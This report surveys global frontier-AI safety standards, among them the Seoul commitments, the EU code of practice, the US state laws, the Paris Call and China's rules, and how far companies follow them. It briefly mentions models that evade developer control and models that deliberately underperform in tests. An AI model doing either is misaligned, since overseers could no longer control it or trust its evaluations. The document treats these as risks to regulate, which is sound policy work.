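# Global AI safety benchmarks and how far companies follow them

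## The pledges, codes, laws and tests that developers are measured against

AI safety benchmarks are the standards that governments, researchers and the public use to judge how safely companies build and release advanced AI. Nearly all of them date from 2023 or later. They mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. They apply to developers, the companies that train such models, and not to the far larger number of firms that only use them. They mostly address severe harms, such as help with making a chemical or biological weapon, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that people can no longer control.

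These standards come from several sources. Some are promises that companies made at international summits. Three American states have passed laws. The European Union has a voluntary code that changes how signatories deal with the regulator. The texts overlap a good deal, but a developer can easily satisfy one while ignoring another.

### Two meanings of "benchmark"

The word "benchmark" covers both practice standards and test suites. A practice standard states what a developer should do, such as test a model before release or publish a policy on severe risks. Pledges, codes, laws and technical standards are all practice standards. A test suite is a fixed set of prompts or tasks that testers run on a model to score how safely it behaves. For example, a tester might give the model several hundred requests for dangerous help and count how many it refuses.

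A practice standard applies to a company, so checking compliance means reading the company's documents, questioning its staff or looking at its records. A test suite scores a model, and the score does not show whether the company had decided beforehand how it would respond to a bad result. A company can follow careful procedures and still release a model that refuses too little, or have no published policy and a model that does well on a given suite.

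Most practice standards call for developers to test their models, but they rarely specify which test suite to use. The commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024, for instance, include internal and external red-teaming (attempts by testers to provoke dangerous behaviour) but set no method for it. Two companies can therefore both keep that promise and produce results that nobody can compare.

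News reports that AI companies fail "global standards" usually refer to standards for company practice. Kachwala's December 2025 Reuters report, *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*, covered the AI Safety Index, a set of company grades from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from intelligent machines. An independent panel of experts assessed the companies and found that none had a robust strategy for controlling the superintelligent systems they were racing to build. The panel was judging company conduct, not models' scores on a shared test. The institute was more careful than the headline and called the global standards "emerging". No global standard had been finished in 2025, and that is still the case.

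### The main practice standards in date order

In the list below, "voluntary" means a company chose to make the promise and the text itself carries no legal penalty. "Binding" means a law imposes the duty whether or not the company agrees. The EU code has its own label, "voluntary with legal effect".

- July 2023, the White House commitments (voluntary). Seven American developers made eight promises to the Biden administration, on matters such as testing models before release and sharing information about risks. Other companies joined later.
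- October 2023, the Hiroshima code of conduct (voluntary). The G7 governments issued it for any organisation that develops advanced AI, and companies take part mainly by reporting on their own practices.
- May 2024, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (voluntary). Sixteen companies made them at a summit in Seoul and four more joined in February 2025.
- December 2024, China's AI Safety Commitments (voluntary). Chinese developers, DeepSeek among them, made these through a national industry alliance. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of company policies that the evaluation group METR keeps, points readers to a Carnegie analysis of how the Chinese promises mirror the Seoul ones.
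- July 2025, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (voluntary with legal effect). It offers developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.
- September 2025, California's SB 53 (binding), and December 2025, New York's RAISE Act (binding). Both oblige the largest developers to disclose how they manage severe risks. The usual means, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lays out, are risk assessments, incident reports and model cards, the documents that developers publish with a model to report its abilities, limits and safety tests.
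- July 2026, Illinois's SB 315 (binding). It follows the California and New York laws in most respects and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, the first such requirement in the United States.
- November 2026, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (voluntary). Governments and companies signed it together at a meeting that the French president hosted.

The three state laws may matter well beyond those states. Legislators in Illinois estimate that the three states hold about 20% of the American population but about 40% of the country's AI market, and on that basis they describe the laws as a de facto national standard, according to Carson (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reaches the same view because a company that sells a frontier model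 across the country will sell it in those states too. The inference looks sound for the big American developers but weaker for a foreign company with little business in those states.

The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits do not begin until a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

### What the Seoul signatories promised

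A safety framework sets out how a developer will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. Several developers voluntarily began publishing such frameworks in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). At the Seoul summit, this practice of a few companies became a shared commitment. The EU code and the state laws have since adopted the same approach.

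Nine of the first sixteen signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The other seven were Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Zhipu (China), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (Abu Dhabi). The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that more signatories were added on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai.

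The full text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) preserves in an archive of AI policy documents, has eight numbered commitments. The core of it runs in four steps:

1. Each company publishes a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, which France held in February 2025.
2. In the framework, the company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it. It explains how it chose them and gives specific examples of situations that would cross the line.
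3. The company describes the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds. These include changes to how the model behaves and strong security for unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy.
4. The company sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It continues developing or deploying the model only if the remaining risk stays below the line. If no safeguard can achieve that, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

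The text allows companies to define a threshold in any way that makes it possible to assess whether a model has crossed it. Many use a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. A threshold may also be based on an estimate of risk, or depend on the safeguards in place or on where the model will operate.

The promise to stop in step four is weaker than it looks, because each company sets its own threshold and judges for itself whether a model has crossed it. Governments have a say in the thresholds only "as appropriate". A company that sets a very high threshold can keep the commitment without ever stopping anything. Signatories may also change their approach if they publish their reasons, and they may withhold commercially sensitive details if disclosure would do disproportionate harm. Under the last of the eight commitments,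 signatories explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks, so a company could satisfy it by stating that outsiders take no part.

The promise to publish is by far the easiest part of the Seoul text to check, because it had a deadline and requires a document that anyone can look for.

### The EU code, Meta's refusal and xAI's one chapter

The EU code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign and adhere to the code can use it to show compliance with the AI Act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance another way. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signers could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The OECD's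 *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026) states that compliance with the code gives companies a "presumption of conformity" with the Act. The Commission makes a weaker claim, calling the code an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance, so signers must still demonstrate that they comply.

Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that it restricts innovation and that Europe had taken a wrong turn on AI (Kroet, 2025). Meta must still meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which began to apply to signers and non-signers on 2 August 2025, but it gave up a convenient way to prove compliance.

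xAI signed the safety and security chapter and left out the other two. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. For severe risks, though, xAI's partial signature puts it in the same position as Google or OpenAI.

The Commission listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, down from the 26 or so that Kroet counted at the start. Many of the smaller ones signed the safety and security chapter, which covers severe risks, but currently have no obligations under it because it applies only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to count as a "systemic risk" under the Act.

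### The Paris Call of November 2026

The newest text is the *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, dated 9 November 2026 and cited here in the French presidency's version (Élysée, 2026). It opens by presenting itself as a continuation of earlier efforts, including the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments. Signatories make three broad commitments.

The most ambitious pledge is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and test methods. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. If they do, it would help solve the problem of test results that nobody can compare.

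The second commitment in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) concerns responsibility. Developers undertake to disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models. They will support external evaluation, meaning tests by people outside the company, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise mechanisms to shut down a model's operations, including during training and when only their own staff are using it. The remaining commitment covers early warning and the sharing of information about serious incidents.

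The Paris declaration sets no dates and no level of risk at which a developer must use the shutdown mechanism. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the declaration lacks teeth, and noted that it has no shared risk limits. In Seoul in 2024, companies promised to stop at a risk level they would choose themselves, but in Paris they promised only to have a way of stopping.

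Published lists of the signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's page from the following day adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for nine countries, and leaves out Japan's Sakana AI, for nine companies. Canada's page describes the statement as open to new endorsements, which would explain the extra countries but not the missing company. The French and Dutch versions also include "verification" among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian version does not.

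### Who has signed what

The table covers twelve developers and the three instruments whose signatories appear on official lists. We took the Seoul signatories from AGORA's copy of the text with the 2025 additions, the EU code's from the European Commission's page, and the Paris Call's from the Dutch and Canadian lists, which agree on all twelve developers. The state laws have no column because developers don't sign them.

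| Developer | Based in | Seoul commitments | EU code | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | US | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | US | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | US | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | US | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | US | Yes | Safety and security chapter only | No |
| Meta | US | Yes | No (refused) | No |
| Mistral AI | France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
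| Black Forest Labs | Germany | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | China | Yes | No | No |
| MiniMax | China | Yes, from 2025 | No | No |
| DeepSeek | China | No | No | No |

All seven American developers signed in Seoul, but they have made different choices since. Location explains some of the remaining differences. No Chinese developer appears on the EU or Paris lists, and neither China nor the United States signed the Paris Call, although Stanciuc reports that the US Treasury Secretary joined the discussion. A developer marked "No" may still have made other promises. DeepSeek's row is empty, but it signed China's own commitments. Google and Meta did not join the Paris Call, but six weeks earlier they had joined the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and audits. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names the accord's six signatories.

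### Four levels of following

A table of signatures shows only who made a promise. A company can follow a practice standard at four levels, and people arguing publicly about compliance often switch between them without noticing.

1. Signing: the company puts its name to the text, or accepts that a law applies to it.
2. Publishing: it produces the documents that the text calls for, such as a safety framework or a model card.
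3. Doing what it published: it runs the tests it described, at the time it said it would, and holds a model back when its own rules require that.
4. Achieving a safe result: its models do not in fact cause the harms that the standard exists to prevent.

In December 2025, ten months after the Seoul deadline, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework, all of them among the twenty signatories. The other eight signatories had not published the framework they had promised. METR's index had earlier listed six of them as having published no framework at all: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two had published something different. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

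Mistral ranks well ahead of Meta by signatures but behind it by published documents. Mistral has signed every text in the table, but it was missing from METR's count. Meta had a published framework, although it turned down the EU code and the Paris Call.

It is much harder for outsiders to see whether a company does what it published. A company may promise in its framework to run tests before each release, but only its records show whether the tests took place in time and whether anyone acted on them. The natural tool is an audit in the strict sense, a check by an outside party with access to internal evidence. Cooley accordingly treats the Illinois law as a shift from disclosure towards verification. But an auditor needs something definite to check against. Carson reports that TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected during the Illinois debate that the law would have private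 auditors make "highly subjective determinations". The industry has an interest in saying so, but the worry is fair where a company has worded its own thresholds loosely.

The other three do not guarantee a safe result. A developer can follow its framework fully and still release a dangerous model, because it set the threshold too high or because its tests missed an ability that users later found. A company that has signed and published nothing may also do no serious harm, perhaps only because its models are too weak to do any. Test suites and records of actual incidents give some evidence about results, but little about the harms that matter most here, since catastrophes are rare and a few years without one are compatible with a fairly high level of risk.

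## How the requirements differ from one text to the next

The EU code, the American state laws and the Seoul commitments all call for much the same things, which are a safety framework with thresholds, a risk assessment before release and some form of publication. They differ on which companies they cover, which harms count and how thorough the testing must be. None of them sets a level of danger that no developer may exceed. China's binding rules, by contrast, mostly concern what a chatbot tells the public.

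The texts require similar enough paperwork that one document can partly serve several of them. METR (2025) released a sample framework that draws mainly on the EU code, and secondarily on SB 53 and METR's own survey of company policies. A developer that filled in the blanks would have a fair first draft for both the EU code and SB 53. However, METR warned that the sample may not fully comply with either, and does not believe it reduces risks to acceptable levels.

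### Which companies the texts cover

Most of the texts sort companies by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into a model.

The EU sets two thresholds for training compute. A model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can generate language, images or video will probably count as general-purpose, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Its developer must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must also meet the heavier duties set out in the code's safety and security chapter. Open-source models are not exempt from these heavier duties. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a law firm's guide, explains that a developer may contest the presumption, and that the Commission may designate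 a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or revise the threshold.

The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the Commission to use those powers. In their statement, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, they explained that they wrote the chapter with about 5 to 15 companies in mind. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years, many of them presumably far from the frontier.

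California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives in full, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that trains one is a "frontier developer". It becomes a "large frontier developer", with much heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law has applied since 1 January 2026. It is the milder successor to SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts.

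New York's RAISE Act originally combined the 10^26 threshold with a second test, computing costs above 100 million dollars, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Amendments of 27 March 2026 aligned the act with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's definitions almost word for word. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York State.

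The Seoul commitments apply to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", according to AGORA's copy of the text, and set no numerical cut-off. Unlike a fixed number, this definition stays current as models improve, but it also lets a signatory argue that its model has fallen behind and is no longer covered.

Developers often keep their training compute secret, so compute thresholds may also leave outsiders unable to tell whether a law covers a given company. California's legislature seems to have recognized this problem. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions and consider whether outsiders can verify which companies they cover. New York's regulator will publish a list of the large developers that have filed a required disclosure statement.

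### One developer under five sets of rules

Take a European developer with revenue of 300 million dollars a year and a single model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

| Text | Does it apply? | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Yes, the model is above 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission; assess and reduce systemic risks, through the code or by other adequate means; report serious incidents; meet the general duties on documentation, copyright and training content |
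| California SB 53 | No, the model is below 10^26 | None |
| New York RAISE Act | No, for the same reason | None |
| Seoul commitments | Only if the company signed | Publish a safety framework with thresholds; possibly nothing for this model, if it trails the frontier |
| China's rules | Only if the company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China | Security assessment, filing with the regulator and tests of the model's answers, whatever the model's size |

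The same model is therefore subject to the full European safety requirements but to none under the two state laws. The developer could contest the EU presumption, and by late 2026 it might have a reasonable case, since a model of this size is probably well behind the best models. The developer is probably too large to use the simplified terms that the code allows small and mid-sized companies.

Suppose that its next model takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Under California law, the company becomes a frontier developer, but not a large one. It must report critical safety incidents, avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish a short transparency report with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It still needs no safety framework or summary of its risk assessments until its revenue passes 500 million dollars. A start-up with billions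 from investors but few customers could therefore train one of the most powerful models in the world and be required to tell Californians very little about its dangers.

### Which risks count

Every developer that follows the EU code's safety chapter has to assess four risks:

- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or materials, where the model makes them easier or more harmful;
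- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The developer must also look for other systemic risks, using a long list that includes major accidents and harm to privacy, democratic processes and non-human welfare. The code sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage.

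SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by both the scale of the harm and the model's role in it. A risk is catastrophic if a developer could foresee that its frontier model would play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm from information that is available elsewhere in much the same form.

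This definition is narrower than the EU list. A campaign in which a model misleads millions of voters counts as harmful manipulation in Europe, but it would normally fall outside California's definition because it doesn't kill anyone or damage property. The EU code also covers models that make cyberattacks easier for human attackers. SB 53's cyberattack clause covers only attacks that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision, so it would seem to exclude attacks in which a criminal uses a model as a tool and directs each step, even if the damage ran to several billion dollars.

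New York copied California's definition and added that a fall in share value is not property damage. The Seoul text uses only the term "severe risks" and lets each company decide which risks qualify.

### What developers must test, and when

The EU code has by far the most detailed procedure. Before a developer puts a model on the market, it goes through a full assessment:

1. It identifies the systemic risks and writes scenarios of how each might come about.
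2. It analyses each risk, which includes testing the model and estimating how probable and how severe the harm would be.
3. It compares the result with risk tiers that it has defined in its framework, and it leaves a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that might fail.
4. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards and starts again. It may not proceed until the risk is acceptable.

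Lighter tests continue at set points during development and after release. The developer must also update its report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless, for instance, the model has not changed.

The code requires testers to bring out the model's abilities at least as well as a real attacker could, and to guard against the model deliberately underperforming. It gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer searched early and found nobody suitable, or the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A model that was on the market before the code came out can serve as the reference if its developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

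Even so, the code names no test suite or passing score, and each company writes its own risk tiers, which must be measurable. Evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art", but *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), by the AI policy non-profit The Future Society, points out that neither the code nor the AI Act settles what makes a practice state-of-the-art, who must take part in deciding, or how to resolve competing claims. The Future Society proposes that the wider community of experts work this out through a continuing process. That seems sensible in such a fast-moving field, but until such a process exists, a developer and the regulator can disagree about the standard with no obvious way to settle it.

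SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten matters, including capability thresholds, outside assessments and risks from the company's internal use of its models. The law doesn't prescribe any particular test, so how much testing a developer must do depends on what it promises in its framework.

New York's version requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten matters, a small but potentially useful change of wording. A company might meet California's requirement with a paragraph on why it seldom uses outside testers, but that would be harder to defend in New York. The New York office in charge of the act may also write further rules, so the requirements could grow without a new law.

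California and New York deal more explicitly than the EU code with models that a company uses only in-house. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California the company may specify another reasonable schedule, while in New York the regulator has to agree to it. The Seoul commitments require an assessment before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.

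### What the public gets to see

The EU code gives regulators more information than California's rules do, but it gives the public less. Under the code, the developer gives the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for such models, its full, unredacted framework and a detailed report on each model, with test results and random samples of the model's answers. The developer publishes summaries of these documents only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Models that qualify as similarly safe or safer need no published report.

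SB 53 requires a large developer to publish the framework itself on its website. The company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why. If it changes the framework materially, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. By the time it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders took part. These summaries can go in a model card. New York has the same rules. The Seoul text also lets companies withhold sensitive details, but it does not require them to describe what they left out.

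Outsiders who compare published documents will learn more from those California requires than from those the EU requires. A European developer that publishes a document with little detail may have a much fuller confidential version.

Incident reports mostly stay confidential, and the deadlines for filing them vary. The EU code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. California allows fifteen days for any critical safety incident and New York 72 hours, but both states shorten the limit to 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The events that trigger a report also differ. If thieves copy a model's weights, the EU code requires a report within five days. In California and New York, the theft counts as an incident under the clause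 on weights only if it leads to death or bodily injury.

### Where the companies' own frameworks agree

The texts leave much to the developer, but a common standard could still exist if the companies had all written similar frameworks. METR compared the twelve published frameworks in December 2025 and looked for nine common elements.

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Absent from |
|---|---|---|
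| Safeguards at deployment, accountability, a process for updates (three elements) | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

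Companies agree most on the least burdensome elements. They all have a process for updating their frameworks, but fewer commit to conditions for stopping or to tests hard enough to reveal a model's full capabilities. METR recorded only whether a framework contains an element, so a vague sentence and a precise rule can be recorded the same way.

The frameworks also differ in which risks they cover. Most include biological weapons and cyberattacks. Only Google DeepMind's and Nvidia's frameworks had a category for manipulation, one of the EU code's four compulsory risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon had all signed the code by then, and xAI had signed its safety chapter, but none of their public frameworks listed manipulation. They may have addressed it in documents for the AI Office, which the public cannot check.

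Even for biological weapons, where nearly everyone agrees that a threshold is needed, the thresholds differ. In the versions that METR compared:

- Anthropic's threshold was a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them.
- OpenAI's "High" threshold was meaningful help for novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021.
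- Google DeepMind's was help for actors with low to medium resources that would lead to additional expected harm "at severe scale", against a baseline without generative AI.
- Microsoft's "high" level included a meaningful improvement in the ability of someone with a science education to develop and deliver a known weapon.
- Meta asked how far the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario.

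If a trial showed that science graduates plan a known biological threat noticeably better with a model than without it, that model would probably cross the threshold in OpenAI's definition. Google DeepMind's definition would still require the company to estimate how much harm would follow. Meta could argue that its model does not uniquely enable anything if it only matches a rival's existing product. All three companies could apply their own rules in good faith to the same evidence and reach different decisions about release.

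Governments have known about this gap since at least the Seoul summit, where 27 nations agreed to work on shared risk thresholds (UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 2024). More than two years later, the Paris Call described a common framework as still to be built.

### Company practice beside older risk standards

Industries such as aviation and medical devices have managed dangerous technology for decades, and international standards draw on their experience. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with two such standards: ISO 31000, on managing risk in any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies that guidance to AI.

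The frameworks are more concrete than the general standards. They name specific dangers, set capability thresholds and sometimes provide for outside testing, which the general standards rarely mention. The standards were not written with frontier AI in mind, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years.

The frameworks mostly lack the reasoning that connects a test result to a risk. In the standards, risk depends on how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A capability threshold records only what a model can do, not how many people would try to misuse that ability, how often they would succeed or how much damage they would cause. Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks often leave the definition of risk and the reasons for choosing a threshold implicit, and recommend that companies justify their thresholds and tie each one to likelihood and severity. The EU code goes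 some way towards this by requiring an estimate of both, but it accepts a verbal label such as "moderate".

Responsibility inside the company is another weak area. The standards make top management accountable for risk and assign oversight to a separate body. The frameworks vary in how clearly they do this, and most are vague about resources. The EU code divides the work into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, provides a legal interpretation and a detailed checklist for that part of the code, which suggests that the wording left companies room for doubt.

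*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from a second Oxford Martin project, examines how much of the EU code was new to companies. The researchers searched public documents from more than a dozen companies for passages that matched each safety measure in the code's third draft. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. This is evidence against the complaint that the drafters invented their requirements from nothing. It is weaker evidence that companies already comply, because a passage shows only what a company wrote, the final code differs from the third draft, and the companies with relevant passages may differ from one measure to the next.

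### What ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework cover

Companies sometimes cite certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, as proof of responsible AI. It is a management system standard, which means it covers how an organisation runs its AI processes as a whole, including risk management. To be certified, an organisation needs an AI policy, assigned roles, a way to assess risks and impacts, internal audits and a process for correcting faults. An outside certifier then checks whether the system exists and works as described.

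The company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk. A certifier can therefore confirm that the company assessed the risk of a biological attack, recorded the result and had the right manager approve it, without deciding whether the model was safe to release. Because the certificate covers the company's management system, two certified companies can release models that differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

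The AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023 by NIST, the American government's standards institute, is voluntary and offers no certificate. Its guidance falls under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, with about 200 suggested actions and a list of risks that includes help with chemical and biological weapons. The framework expressly leaves risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organisation will accept, to its users.

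Both documents now have some legal weight, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. A company that incorporates these documents gets a method from them, but it must still choose the threshold itself.

### The European harmonised standards

In EU product law, a harmonised standard is a technical standard that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to it, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. The AI Act provides for such standards for frontier models and lets developers rely on the code of practice until one is published.

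The main standards work so far is on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A joint committee of the bodies CEN and CENELEC has been drafting these standards. It missed its original deadline in 2025, and its first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment only in October of that year. The Commission then proposed delaying the rules that depended on the standards, and the EU adopted a delay in 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the rules for certain high-risk systems now start in December 2027, and those for systems inside regulated products in August 2028. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), in an update of 21 October 2026, also puts the act's full effect in 2028.

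The duties of frontier developers stayed on schedule, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models placed on the market before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code remains the closest thing these developers have to an official European technical standard.

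### China's rules and recommended standards

China regulates the service more than the model. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, bind companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. They do not cover research or internal use. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. The measures are short and general, and national standards supply the technical content.

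China's GB/T 45654-2025 has applied since November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so a company may in principle ignore it. But the authorities use such standards to judge companies' filings, which gives a provider that wants to launch good reason to follow them. The EU code has a similar status.

Unlike the Western texts, the Chinese standard sets pass marks. A provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set of legitimate ones. The standard mainly covers illegal or politically forbidden content, discrimination, commercial violations and breaches of personal rights. A model could pass easily and still be able to help with a cyberattack in ways that the question bank doesn't test.

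Frontier risks appear mainly in guidance. Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, recommends precautions against loss of human control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no capability threshold at which a developer would have to stop.

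## Checking what companies publish against what they promised

Researchers with no access to a company's internal records can still compare its promises with what it has published. This is called a document audit, though it is not an audit in the strict sense because it uses no internal evidence. It is fairly cheap, and anyone who doubts the result can check the same documents.

Researchers and watchdog groups have checked what companies publish against two sets of promises, their 2023 commitments to the White House and their Seoul promise to publish a safety framework. The Foundation Model Transparency Index uses the same method but checks for disclosures that its researchers chose themselves.

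### How a promise becomes a score

The method has four steps:

1. The researchers split a promise into indicators, narrow statements that are either true or false of a company.
2. For each indicator, they decide what would count as sufficient evidence.
3. They search the company's public documents, such as model cards, policies, blog posts and research papers.
4. They give the company a 1 if they find sufficient evidence and a 0 if they don't. A company that has published nothing on the point gets the same 0 as one that has published something too vague.

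Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked companies' public disclosures against all eight White House commitments. The original text is three pages long and doesn't specify what a company would have to do to keep its word. They divided it into 30 indicators, each a verbatim excerpt, and scored the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. They accepted only information that a company had itself released by 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company had control over its own score.

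Two of the researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%. This agreement is decent but not outstanding, since two people assigning ones and zeros at random, in roughly equal numbers, would agree about half the time. The whole team discussed the other 117 items until they agreed on a score. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments and to doubts about how they apply to each company.

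Some of the final scores could easily have gone the other way. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI, including OpenAI, which launched a 2 million dollar fund for AI education with Microsoft. The fund's description mentioned the capabilities of AI, but the commitment also lists its nature, limitations and impact.

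### Results for the White House commitments

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple scored lowest at 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' existing practices were closer to the commitments.

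Scores varied about as much between commitments as between companies.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and other marks of origin on AI-made content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
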